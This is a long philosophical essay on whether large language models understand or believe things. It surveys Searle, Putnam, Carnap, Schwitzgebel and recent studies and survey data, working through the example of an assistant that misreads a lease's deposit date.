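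The argument shows that the doctor needs to tell sound processes from unsound ones, but it is less clear that this distinction must be about understanding. The owner of a thermometer may also want to know whether it will work in unusual conditions, without asking what it understands. But she has few questions about a thermometer, whereas the doctor wants to know whether the model connects causes, symptoms and treatments correctly, which is much closer to what we ask about a medical student.

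On one account, understanding something means being able to do the right things with it. Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers. Roughly, we say the pupil has understood when he can go on correctly, whatever passes through his mind. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt's account requires neither subjective awareness nor true beliefs. Brain Inspired's *Understanding in Machines and Humans* reports that he and his colleagues have begun work on a possible benchmark for degrees of understanding in people and machines. On an ability account, the assistant understands the lease to some extent, because it applied the due date to a payment on 3 March but couldn't handle a change of wording.

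Other philosophers hold that to understand why a payment is late, someone must grasp what its lateness depends on and what would happen if that changed. The tenant could test whether an assistant grasps this by editing the lease. If she moved only the start of the tenancy, from 15 March to 22 March, the deposit would still be due on 1 March. If she moved the due date to 5 March, a payment on 3 March would be on time. An assistant whose answers changed with the wrong date would not understand why the fee applies, even if all its answers about the original lease had been correct. This account works well for understanding why something is so, but it explains little about what it takes to understand the word "deposit".

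On a third account, understanding requires an internal model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines systematic understanding as having a model of some subject that captures some of its regularities and supports adequate predictions. Memorising isn't enough, because it doesn't compress anything. A system could store 31 separate verdicts on whether a payment on each day of March would be late, or it could store the due date and the rule that later payments are late. Only the second method would still give the right answers for April. The definition is deliberately undemanding. Applying it to LLMs raises the question of whether they understand human language in this sense, and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world. A network might model how leases are worded well enough to write a convincing one without modelling who owes what to whom.

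Queloz and Beckmann think that all such accounts go wrong about LLMs if they assume that one mechanism lies behind everything a system can do with a subject. The assumption works well enough for people. A student who can explain a theorem can usually apply it, and if she can't explain it, we take that as a sign that she doesn't really understand it. In an LLM, many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel on the same answer, and they may reinforce, replace or override one another. Perhaps one sound mechanism linked the deposit to its due date, but the answer came from a cruder one that picked the date nearest to some word in the tenant's second question. In that case, neither the answer of 15 March nor the two correct answers would settle whether the sound mechanism was there. Queloz and Beckmann propose that a system understands something when sound mechanisms reliably come into play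 and control its output. By that standard the assistant has at best part of what understanding the lease requires, and only someone who could examine the network would know which part.

### The Chinese room

These accounts all allow a machine to understand something because of how it is organised or what it can do. John Searle's Chinese room, which Cappelen and Dever tried to answer, is an argument that no program could be enough. Searle, who knew no Chinese, published it in 1980 with himself as the man in the room. He had a story in Chinese, some questions about it, and rules in English that told him which symbols to pass out in response to which others, purely by their shapes. His answers were as good as a native speaker's. The programs he had in mind answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. The argument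 has two premises:

1. The man in the room carries out the program and doesn't understand Chinese.
2. If carrying out the program isn't enough to make him understand Chinese, it isn't enough to make anything else understand it.

It follows that running a program is never enough for understanding.

The first premise is a judgment about a case, and Searle's critics usually accept it. The second depends on a theory of what could do the understanding. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

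The verdict on the man is as clear as before. But to reach a verdict on the system, Searle now needs the principle that a person understands whatever a system inside him understands, and ordinary speakers have had no reason to form a view on it. The principle doesn't hold for everything a system can do. Someone who memorised a chess program written entirely in numbers could win games without knowing that he was playing chess. Searle could reply that understanding, unlike winning, isn't a matter of making the right moves, but that is another theoretical claim.

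He also thought it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could understand Chinese together if the man didn't understand it alone. This is a second verdict, about the whole room, and picturing a man with bits of paper may make it seem more obvious than it is. A network with 70 billion adjustable numbers may use nearly all of them to produce each token. A man who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would need more than 2,000 years to produce one token. A pollster would have to explain this scale and ask about the man and the room separately.

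Queloz and Beckmann describe a jury with the same gap between part and whole. Each morning a new panel of jurors reads some of the notes that earlier panels left and adds its own. No juror ever understands the whole case, but the jury eventually returns a verdict, and it is unclear whether the jury itself understands the case. If the systems reply is right, the assistant is in the same position, since none of its parts understands a lease. On Searle's view, the assistant would understand nothing even if it had given the correct date every time.

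### Experience and contact with the world

The man in the room lacks something, and it may be the experience of understanding Chinese. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) denies that understanding requires experience and concludes that LLMs have a genuine form of understanding that involves no feeling. It adds that accepting this requires us to revise our inherited concepts of understanding. That seems to concede a good deal to those who think understanding requires experience, because if our concept had never required it, we would have nothing to revise.

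Ordinary cases are a better argument against the requirement. People often feel sure they understand how a bicycle works and then can't draw one that would move, so the feeling isn't enough for understanding. It may not be necessary at every moment either, since we say that a woman in dreamless sleep understands English. A defender can reply that she will have experiences when she wakes, and that nothing without any experiences has ever understood anything. This is true of every clear case so far, but until recently nothing without experiences could hold a conversation about a lease. If the requirement is right, the brother can't tell from the exchange whether the assistant understood.

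The other candidate is contact with the things words refer to. The linguist Emily Bender imagines someone who knows neither Thai nor its alphabet and is locked in a library of Thai books. As *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) retells it, this person might learn from patterns in the books how to produce suitable replies, but would still never understand Thai. The case resembles Searle's but supports a different claim, since Searle's man receives a finished program, whereas Bender asks what anyone could learn from text. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) goes further, offering a "semi-formal proof", built on what its title calls an inherent ambiguity barrier, that LLMs can't understand what they say. It adds that this should surprise nobody, since people can't learn a language just by listening to the radio and LLMs train only on text. However, many current models also train on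 images and sound. The claim about the radio is plausible for people, but a machine that processes vastly more text than anyone could hear might learn in ways people can't.

How much contact matters may also depend on the word. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates inferential meaning, which a word has through its connections with other words and sentences, from referential meaning, which it has through its connection with things. "Due", "late" and "deposit" get much of their meaning from rules, such as the rule that a payment after the due date is late. "Damp" and "radiator" depend more on what people see and touch. A system with no senses could then understand the payment clauses of a lease better than the clause about mould. The flatmate could insist that even "deposit" means nothing to something that has never had money to lose, but she would need to say why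 losing money is part of what the word means.

### A test with a stated definition

According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), disputes over whether current systems understand often come from different assumptions about which of these criteria are necessary. One way to make progress is to choose a definition and test for it, as Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) did in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example or definition valid (1) or invalid (0). One function, *f\**, is correct, and understanding the concept means having *f* = *f\**.

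Nobody could check every example, but we don't need to with people, because they misunderstand in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way, so one good question will reveal her mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "keystone" for a smallest set of questions that rules out all such misunderstandings. Any person who answers the whole keystone correctly must have *f* = *f\**. An LLM that answers it correctly but still has a different *f* has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend.

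"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" uses a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Wrong overall | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | 27.5% | 23.5% | 33% |
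| Generate | Construct a game with a strictly dominant strategy | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku so that it is a true example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

(For classification, the table gives plain error rates, on which guessing would score 50 per cent. Mancoridis and colleagues double these figures, so that guessing scores 1.) In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that they didn't. The researchers also tested the models' coherence by having them produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge their own work. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its earlier answer about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini's did so about 1.5 per cent of the time.

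The test included no human group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, but plenty of students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then misapply it. They accept that a definition may be too weak a keystone, since we might not say a student understands the quadratic formula until we have seen her use it. When they added classification questions to the keystone, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions, which is more convincing than the original result. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates can't be carried over to current ones.

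The definition also leaves no room for partial understanding, because a single mistake anywhere makes *f* differ from *f\**. Someone who holds an ability account could reject it as too strict and say that these models partly understood many of the concepts. Searle would reject it as too lenient, because he wouldn't accept even a perfect score as proof of understanding. But both should accept that a good definition of a concept from these models was a poor guide to whether they could use it. A clear explanation of what a deposit is would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant will get the tenant's date right.

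### Understanding as a travelling concept

Stokhof thinks looking for the right definition is a mistake. He argues that conceptual analysis and conceptual engineering both treat understanding as one property, which a system has or lacks according to definite criteria. Analysts hope to uncover these criteria, and conceptual engineers hope to improve them. He holds instead that understanding is a travelling concept, which people use in many practices and which takes on somewhat different features in each. His example is explanation. We explain why a friend is angry, why an experiment came out as it did, and how to do calculus, and it would be strange to ask which of these is real explanation. He compares a change in how we apply a concept to seeing the rabbit in a drawing that had looked like a duck. The viewer hasn't corrected an error, and can still see the duck.

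People can misuse a concept within a practice, and they can make it more precise when they need to, as lawyers do when they define the terms of a contract. Practices also have to serve some purpose, and the physical world and human bodies limit which ones can work. But Stokhof thinks these limits always leave alternatives, and that choosing among them is ultimately a decision. Jerry Fodor once complained about a young philosopher who thought it was up to us whether animals can be said to hear, since "it's our word". Stokhof agrees with the young philosopher, but adds that whether the decision is a good one is a separate question.

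He starts from an ability account of understanding, but he thinks we ascribe the ability only together with many others, such as responding, caring and deliberating. Whether we count a machine as understanding depends on whether it can take part in practices that matter to us. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it shocked chess enthusiasts but made little difference to anyone else, whereas chat assistants do what most people do every day. A participant also needs some autonomy. In a conversation, it should be able to raise a related topic or offer a new perspective in a way others can follow. A calculator can't do this, and a machine that picks lottery numbers is unpredictable, but not in a way others can follow.

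A participant must also be accountable, which means being able and willing to justify what it says and answer objections. Stokhof allows that a system can give a wrong answer and still understand the language. Listing glue as a pizza ingredient is different, since every speaker knows that glue isn't food. The answer of 15 March is more like an ordinary mistake, because a careless person might make it. If the tenant asked which clause sets that date, an accountable speaker would look, find that the clause is about the start of the tenancy, and withdraw the answer. A system that gave up whichever date she questioned, as some models gave up Madrid in the study by Sokol and colleagues, would not be accountable in this sense.

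Stokhof gives most weight to having a body. Tests of human understanding are often verbal, but he thinks they stand in for tests of the ability to act. If someone says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but can't find either on a map, we wouldn't say she knows where Amsterdam is. He concludes that chatbots without bodies can't be said to understand language in the way humans do, and that anyone who insists on calling what they do "understanding" is forking the concept into two. Systems that also act might undo the fork, but he doesn't think the present concept settles whether they would. A person and an AI system may both book a table, and perhaps it doesn't matter that only one of them used a body. It is harder to say whether a system that texts a grieving friend does the same thing as someone who hugs him.

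Stokhof says he isn't trying to answer the yes-or-no question of whether such systems understand, and for many purposes he replaces it with better questions. The assistant may understand the lease well enough for a tenant who will check the date herself, but not for a lawyer who won't. Both claims can be true, and both can be tested. This would be a complete answer if the brother and the lawyer disagreed only about how much understanding was enough.

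The flatmate, however, said that the assistant understands nothing. A different comparison class can make good understanding count as poor, but it can't explain why something has any understanding at all. Stokhof also needs a lower limit, and he sets it with the kind of criterion a conceptual analyst would offer. He says that his watch, which reminds him to stand up every hour even when he is ill, doesn't understand because it can't work out the right response to different situations.

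The fork raises a similar problem, because we need some way to tell whether a concept has split into two or has travelled and remained recognisably the same. Stokhof says there is no general answer to what can change and what has to stay. He still judges that calling a chatbot's performance "understanding language" would be a fork, on the grounds that human understanding is tied to bodily action. The brother could accept that about humans and reply that the concept has merely travelled to a new practice, reading documents on request, in which bodies matter less. The idea of a travelling concept does not show that he is wrong.

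Queloz and Beckmann would object for another reason. A doctor with a patient can't wait for practices to settle, and if she judges the model as she would judge a colleague, she will infer too much from one good answer. They conclude that we should redesign the concept of understanding for LLMs. Stokhof could reply that people in any practice adopt stricter criteria when they need more precision, as these doctors do, and that the older concept can stay in use alongside the new one. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether the doctor's criteria should become the standard for everyone who asks what an LLM understands. Stokhof leaves that open, since he thinks it is "up to us to decide" how we use our words. He says that the chatbots he discusses don't understand language as humans do, but he declines to say whether the human way is the only way to understand it, which is what the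 brother and the flatmate disagree about.

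## The view that open cases call for a decision

Some philosophers think that we have to decide whether to apply words like "believe" and "understand" to machines. If the existing use of a word leaves a case open, they say, there is no correct answer for a survey or a theory to uncover, so speakers have to choose whether to extend the word. People can still argue about whether that choice is a good one.

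### Oscar and the robots' robots

In *Robots* (1964), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a robot called Oscar who is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being. The best psychological theory of Oscar describes the same states as the best theory of us, with the same connections to each other and to behaviour. Only the physical basis differs, so that when a person who sees red has a certain brain process, Oscar has an electronic switch in the "on" position. Putnam says that Oscar then has the "sensation" of red, and asks whether we may remove the quotation marks.

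He finds no good argument on either side. People say that a robot only plays back its programmer's wit, as a gramophone plays music, but a robot that learns could make jokes its programmer never thought of. They also object that someone could reprogram Oscar, but a future brain surgeon might do the same to a person. And if we discovered that superintelligent creators had designed us, we wouldn't conclude that we had never been conscious.

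The arguments in Oscar's favour do no better. Suppose a materialist says that the sensation of red is a physical state. Call the human state P1 and Oscar's P2. The sensation might be P1, which Oscar lacks, or "P1 or P2", which he has, and the materialist can't tell us which. Others said that psychological words get their meaning from their place in a theory, an idea that Lewis later developed into his method. Putnam objected that any theory might be false, so on this view it would make sense to say "I think that I have a severe pain, but I'm not sure." The objection is strong for pain but weaker for belief, because people quite often say they aren't sure whether they believe something.

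The philosopher Paul Ziff had suggested to Putnam that Oscar can't be conscious because he isn't alive. If something in the garden looks and grows like a flower but turns out to consist of gears and wheels, we call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Putnam answered that plants don't do much, so we classify them by structure, but that behaviour and its organisation count for more with anything that acts like an animal. The two criteria conflict in Oscar's case. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) defends a view close to Ziff's, that we can literally ascribe psychological states only to living creatures. If that is right, Putnam's question has an answer and doesn't call for a decision.

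Putnam's positive argument concerns robots who build machines of their own, which he writes as ROBOTS. A robot philosopher can imagine being a ROBOT with sensations, and may conclude that ROBOTS might or might not have sensations and that no robot will ever find out. Putnam thinks we can see that this is a mistake, because the robot philosopher already has a full physical and psychological description of the ROBOT and no reason to suppose that it leaves out a hidden property. Putnam holds that we stand to Oscar as Oscar stands to a ROBOT, so whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat them as members of our linguistic community, and until we do, the statement that they are conscious is neither true nor false. Putnam also says that Oscar's "knowing" plays the role that knowing plays in us, but that whether it is knowing depends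 on the same decision.

This analogy is less neutral than it looks. We readily agree that nothing is hidden from the robot philosopher because we think of him as a machine whose "sensations" belong in quotation marks. If he does have sensations, his question about ROBOTS is the same as our question about him, and it is no more obviously a mistake. In the rest of his case, Putnam goes through a series of arguments that fail, which doesn't show that a better one could never succeed.

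The assistant that read the lease also differs greatly from Oscar, the robot Putnam chose as the most favourable case for the robots. Putnam accepted Ziff's premise that only living things are conscious and argued that usage doesn't settle whether Oscar is alive. Hardly anyone would call the assistant alive, so by that premise it isn't conscious, and nobody has to decide whether it is. Whether it believes anything could still be an open question, because Putnam didn't extend the premise to belief.

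### Replacing a concept on purpose

Putnam said that his purpose was to find out what our concepts are, not to improve them. For the German-born philosopher Rudolf Carnap, improving them was the main task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap* compares the philosopher, as Carnap saw the role, to an architect, who asks how we want things to be. Carnap's method, explication, replaces an inexact concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). The philosopher first uses examples to clarify which use of the old concept matters, then looks for a replacement that satisfies four criteria well enough.

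Carnap's example is the replacement of "warmer", as people judge it by touch, with "temperature". The new concept has to meet four criteria, each a matter of degree. It has to be similar to the old concept, and what feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. It has to be exact, and thermometers provide definite rules for its use. It has to be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that scientists can use it to state general laws, such as the gas laws. It should also be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

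Similarity doesn't require the two concepts to cover the same things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap held that the everyday concept of fish originally applied to whales, and that biologists excluded them because a narrower concept was more useful. On this account, people who called whales fish weren't making the mistake we usually attribute to them. An explication can therefore overturn clear cases as well as settle open ones. There is also no single correct explicatum, since people with different purposes may need different ones.

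Sometimes a single word needs two replacements. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, and Carnap found that they could mean either of two things. With *P(H)* for the probability of a hypothesis *H*, and *P(H | E)* for its probability given the evidence *E*, he distinguished:

- absolute confirmation: *P(H | E)* is above some chosen threshold
- incremental confirmation: *P(H | E)* is greater than *P(H)*

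Let *H* be the hypothesis that the tenant's assistant would say 1 March for nearly every wording of her question. If its first two answers raise the probability of *H* from 0.3 to 0.6, and the threshold for absolute confirmation is 0.9, they confirm *H* incrementally but not absolutely. The distinction also explained why several plausible assumptions about confirmation had together seemed to imply that every statement confirms every other. Some of the assumptions were true of incremental confirmation and others of absolute confirmation.

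Jackson called the mathematicians' decision to exclude one from the primes "conceptual engineering". Conceptual engineering is broader than explication because it needn't have a scientific purpose or an exact result.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel's belief*, which leaves out experience, is a replacement of this kind. In his draft book *AI and Consciousness*, he argues that experts don't know whether near-term AI systems will be conscious and that society won't know either. If that is right, anyone who needs to say what a machine takes to be true will want a word that doesn't depend on the answer. Schwitzgebel gives five conditions for a language model to believe* a claim:

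1. When someone asks it directly, it consistently states the claim or something equivalent.
2. It often states the claim, or things that fit with it, when the claim bears on something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies the claim, says it doesn't know, or denies something that plainly follows from the claim and its other beliefs*.
4. When the claim and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly draws the conclusion, or enters a state that makes it likely to do so later.
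5. All of this is fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against the claim.

In the lease case, the assistant did well on the fourth condition when it worked out that a payment on 3 March would be late. It did badly on the first and third, because it gave 1 March for one wording of the question and 15 March for another, and on the fifth, because the tenant had given it no new evidence between the two answers. Schwitzgebel says the conditions are deliberately imprecise, like those for personality traits, and that a system need only meet them well enough for the purpose at hand. But the tenant wanted to know the last day she could pay, and for that purpose an assistant that changes the date when she says "security money" doesn't believe* that the deposit is due on 1 March.

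The conditions are easier to picture in a nursing assistant robot that Schwitzgebel describes. The robot goes to the second drawer on the left when a patient needs pills. When someone secretly moves the pills, the robot goes to the old drawer, asks whether anybody has moved them and starts to search. It is natural to say that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer, and hard to explain what it did without saying something similar.

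### How consistent the answers are

Schwitzgebel judged in March 2025 that language models didn't generally meet his conditions. Besides the confusion about manganese, he found that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes eggs to waffles, and sometimes neither. The evidence from 2026 is more favorable to the models, but it varies across the five conditions.

The second and fourth conditions require a model to use the same claim in different tasks. Smolin and Wilder's results with bets and diagnoses are encouraging here, though their tests covered judgements under uncertainty rather than plain facts such as a date in a document.

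The fifth condition has proved harder to meet. A supplement to a March 2026 version of the study by Sokol and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted manipulation on all five of the claims tested. The May 2026 version makes a weaker claim. The newer models often identified the contradiction that the user was trying to create and rejected the premise behind it, and some would fail the task rather than give up the claim. But Sokol and colleagues found that the models remained vulnerable to sceptical arguments about knowledge and about the argument itself. They add that people usually revise such basic commitments only under sustained social pressure or in the face of extraordinary evidence, not after a single exchange of arguments. So even these models were less steady than people about some things that nearly everyone knows.

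A model can also satisfy the first condition and do badly on the fifth. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. It compared claims that a model gave the same probability but that differed on a separate measure of stability. In 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, the model shifted more on the less stable claims when a user repeatedly challenged it. Asking the assistant once how sure it is about 1 March would therefore not show how it would respond if the tenant objected. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so the percentage may not hold for those.

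A model may also seem inconsistent because it answered a different question from the one asked. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) studies what happens when a user states a false belief and asks the model to confirm that the user holds it. Models often fail to do so, and the study found that their tendency to check facts can interfere. Instead of saying "yes, you believe that," a model may respond to the falsehood. A count of wrong answers would make such a model look confused about the user's belief, even if it isn't. Anyone who applies the first condition therefore has to check that the rewordings ask the same thing.

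So a strong model in 2026 plausibly believes* that Paris is the capital of France, at least when nobody is trying to argue it out of the claim. Whether it believes* a date it has just read in a lease needs to be tested case by case. The tenant could test this by rewording her question ten times and then telling the assistant, without giving a reason, that it was wrong.

### Dropping the asterisk

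Schwitzgebel doesn't expect people to go on making the distinction, because an asterisk is awkward to say aloud, even for someone convinced that robots have no experiences. He predicts that people will use the familiar word loosely until that use no longer seems an extension or an analogy "but just the literal meaning". Asking whether robots really believe things would then seem "a philosopher's quibble". People would still care whether machines were conscious, but they would need other words to discuss it.

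This is a forecast that "believe" will come to express a different concept, as "computer" did. It is not a forecast that people will discover that they were wrong about machines. In today's sense of the word, such robots would still be in-between cases at best. (Whether later usage could also show what was true earlier is a separate question.)

There are small signs of the change among researchers, and of resistance to it. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) uses "beliefs" in its title but "belief-like representations" in its abstract, so the asterisk does seem easy to lose in a title. In a blog post, *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts a talk about medical decisions by LLMs. When the speaker mentioned the models' "reported beliefs", someone in the audience immediately asked why he had to use that word. When told that it wasn't clear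 that models have beliefs as people do, the speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, expects his readers to have immediate and opposite opinions. He treats the question as part of a search for useful ways to describe how models make decisions, which is close to asking whether they have beliefs*. These examples don't show that the forecast is coming true.

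### Changing the subject

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's method in 1963. He said that giving scientific definitions to someone puzzled by an everyday concept is like giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, uses an example to show that the objection has substance. Suppose a plate feels warm to one person and cold to another, and neither seems to be wrong. The plate can't be both, so it seems to follow that it is neither. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because one of the two people has misjudged it. But we still don't know what was wrong with the original reasoning about warmth.

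Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some of them. A bacteriologist who cuts her samples with a microtome, which makes extremely thin slices, isn't evading a problem about how to use a pocketknife. He also thought that many philosophical problems come from imprecise wording, so nothing is lost if they disappear. The philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out that the comparison is flawed because the bacteriologist only needs to cut her samples, while someone who wants to understand an ordinary concept has a problem about ordinary language itself.

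How much this matters for belief* depends on what the person asking wants to know. An engineer who wants to predict what the assistant will say next is like the bacteriologist, and belief* gives her what she needs. The flatmate said that the assistant doesn't believe anything, and telling her that it believes* something doesn't answer her. Pinder distinguishes partial explication, in which people adopt a new concept alongside the old one, from full explication, in which they also stop using the old one in the relevant contexts. As long as people keep the asterisk, Schwitzgebel's proposal is partial, and the flatmate can still say what she means. If they drop it, her sentence will express a different claim, and she will need new words for what she meant.

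A partial explication can even help with the original question. Maher suggested proving something about the new concept and then checking whether the argument also holds for the old one. On Schwitzgebel's account, belief requires everything belief* requires, plus experience. So if the assistant doesn't believe* that the deposit is due on 1 March, it doesn't believe it either. The inference doesn't work in the other direction, and it depends on an account of belief that the brother may reject.

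Strawson's objection applies less to Putnam than to Carnap. If our concept doesn't settle Oscar's case, we can extend it to him without changing how it already applies, whereas excluding whales from the fish did change how "fish" applied. But this defence works only for cases that really are open. The flatmate thinks the existing concept already excludes the assistant, so she would regard a "decision" to include it as a change of subject.

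### Decisions that nobody makes

A decision also needs someone with the authority to make it, and no group, including psychologists, has that authority over the word "believe". Astronomers could redefine "planet" because people generally defer to them about planets. Pinder recounts that they had found Eris, an object more massive than Pluto, and couldn't say whether it was a tenth planet, so in 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excluded both.

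One reply is to limit the decision to research papers. A physicist who has replaced "warmer" with "temperature" in her theories can still say at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. Likewise, researchers can agree to write "belief*" in their papers without changing how anyone else uses "belief". This would work as long as their readers didn't confuse the two words.

Schwitzgebel's forecast suggests a different reply, that usage could change without a collective decision. He calls it an account of how we will "decide" that robots believe, but he describes many people who each find the old word convenient. Meanings have often changed this way, without anyone controlling them. Putnam's commentator at the 1964 symposium already suspected that this would happen with robots. He didn't doubt that "we might helplessly" accept a talking robot as a fellow speaker.

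The reply defends the claim that there is nothing to discover, since a drift in meaning isn't a discovery either. It gives less support to the advice to choose well. If people will come to say that machines believe things whatever philosophers recommend, we can only use Carnap's criteria afterwards to judge whether the new concept is any good. The criteria might still have some influence early on, while seminar audiences still challenge speakers over the word.

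### Moral conclusions in a choice of words

The choice may also commit people to moral conclusions they haven't considered. Putnam called his question the problem of the "civil rights of robots". He preferred to extend the concept of consciousness to robots, because he thought discriminating between beings by whether their parts are soft or hard was as silly as discriminating by skin colour. His commentator thought him "too ready to give robots the vote".

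Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, explains that such choices involve more than labels, because our concepts determine what we count as a reason for what. Adopting a concept therefore means accepting a whole pattern of reasoning with it. If the assistant believes that the deposit is due on 1 March and writes 15 March, the tenant may have reason to ask whether it lied. If it can lie, she may have reason to blame it. Someone who starts saying "believes" because it makes the assistant's answers easier to predict might find that she has also accepted this reasoning about lying and blame.

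Belief* is partly a safeguard against this. The term implies nothing about experience, so it gives nobody a reason to think that the assistant can suffer. But if people drop the asterisk and keep reasoning from the word "believe" as they always have, they may draw the old conclusions without any new evidence about machines. Schwitzgebel expects people to go on debating consciousness in other terms, which would prevent this if they remembered that the meaning of "believe" had changed.

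Queloz himself responds by asking for the reasons behind a concept, which he calls "reasons for reasons", as well as the reasons that follow from it. An engineer could say that she needs "believes*" to predict errors, and others could then ask whether that need justifies using the word in a courtroom, where it would help to settle who was to blame. Moral considerations still bear on the choice, but this approach opens them to challenge.

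Putnam could say that his moral argument was never hidden. If the facts and the existing concept leave the matter open, fairness is a good reason to choose one way. But exclusion seems unfair mainly if it wrongs someone, and many people would want to know whether a robot is conscious before agreeing that it does. Putnam can avoid this circle by appealing only to the principle that we should treat like cases alike. That is a strong argument for Oscar, who by stipulation matches us in every psychological respect. But the assistant differs from the tenant in what it wants, what it remembers after the conversation ends and what it can do about a missed payment, so someone could refuse to call it a believer without being prejudiced against hardware.

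## What people say about the minds of AI systems

The flatmate thinks that existing usage of "believe" and "understand" already excludes the assistant, the brother thinks that it includes the assistant, and others think that it does neither. Who is right depends partly on how people use the words. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have collected a good deal of evidence about this, much of it since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. None of the surveys below included a case like the lease one, with a question about whether the assistant believed a particular thing or understood a particular document. Most were about a whole class of machines, and more of them were about consciousness than about belief or understanding.

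### Robots with thoughts and intentions

A small Swedish survey comes fairly close to asking whether people think robots have beliefs. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) gave 66 people a questionnaire on whether robots have thoughts and intentions. They avoided the word "mind", which can also cover feelings and sensations, because they wanted to ask about states like belief without bringing in experience.

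Participants rated their agreement with three statements and then picked the one that best matched their view. For today's robots, the statements were (in translation) "Today's robots have thoughts and intentions", "Today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions", and "I don't know whether today's robots have thoughts and intentions". A second set covered whether robots, including future ones, can in principle have thoughts and intentions, with one statement each for yes, no, and don't know.

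| Answer | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| They have (or can have) thoughts and intentions | 4.5% (3 people) | 18.2% (12) |
| Don't know | 24.2% (16) | 30.3% (20) |
| They lack (or cannot have) them | 71.2% (47) | 51.5% (34) |

Of the 47 people who said that today's robots don't have thoughts, at least 13 didn't deny that robots could have them, so these 13 didn't think that the concept of a thought rules out machines. Those who denied that robots have thoughts mostly said that robots are programmed, or that they lack a biological basis or consciousness. Some allowed that a robot could simulate thinking, but said that what goes on inside it is fundamentally different from human thought. The few who affirmed that robots have thoughts said the answer depends on how one defines thinking.

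The 16 people (24.2 per cent) who chose "don't know" gave different kinds of reasons. Some were unsure what AI can do, some said they knew too little about it, and some found the word "thinking" ambiguous. The survey counted all of these answers together. But if an engineer fully explained how a robot works, people in the first two groups might reach a firm answer, while those who found the word ambiguous might still not have one.

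If the English translation is faithful, the wording of the first set also favoured denial. Only the denial contains the word "genuine", so someone who thinks that robots have thoughts of a sort could agree with both statements, and would probably pick the denial if made to choose. The second set omits the word, so some of the fall from 71.2 to 51.5 per cent may come from this change rather than from the difference between present and future robots.

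Thellman and colleagues then asked participants to consider 15 claims about the mind, such as "Thinking requires a nervous system" and "Insects can think", and to answer the question about robots in principle again. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer as before. This stability is encouraging because the majority rule counts considered verdicts. But participants considered the claims for only a few minutes, by ticking boxes, and some may have repeated their recent answer just to be consistent.

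This was a pilot study, and its researchers acknowledge its limits. They used a convenience sample with a median age of 27. Even a random sample of 66 would have a margin of error of eleven or twelve percentage points on the two main figures. Participants may also have interpreted "thoughts and intentions" differently. The questionnaire did not describe a particular robot, so someone who pictured a robot vacuum cleaner and denied that it had thoughts may think differently about an assistant that can read a lease.

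### Counting the people who say yes

Surveys about LLMs have more often been about consciousness, which the brother never claimed for the assistant. They still bear on his dispute with the flatmate, because people who think that belief requires experience and that the assistant has none will deny that it believes anything. They also show how easily a survey's summary can misrepresent what people said.

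*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 300 people in the United States. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* summarized the result as "Most people say yes". Participants had placed ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 100 rather than answering yes or no, and the majority consisted of everyone who chose a number above 1.

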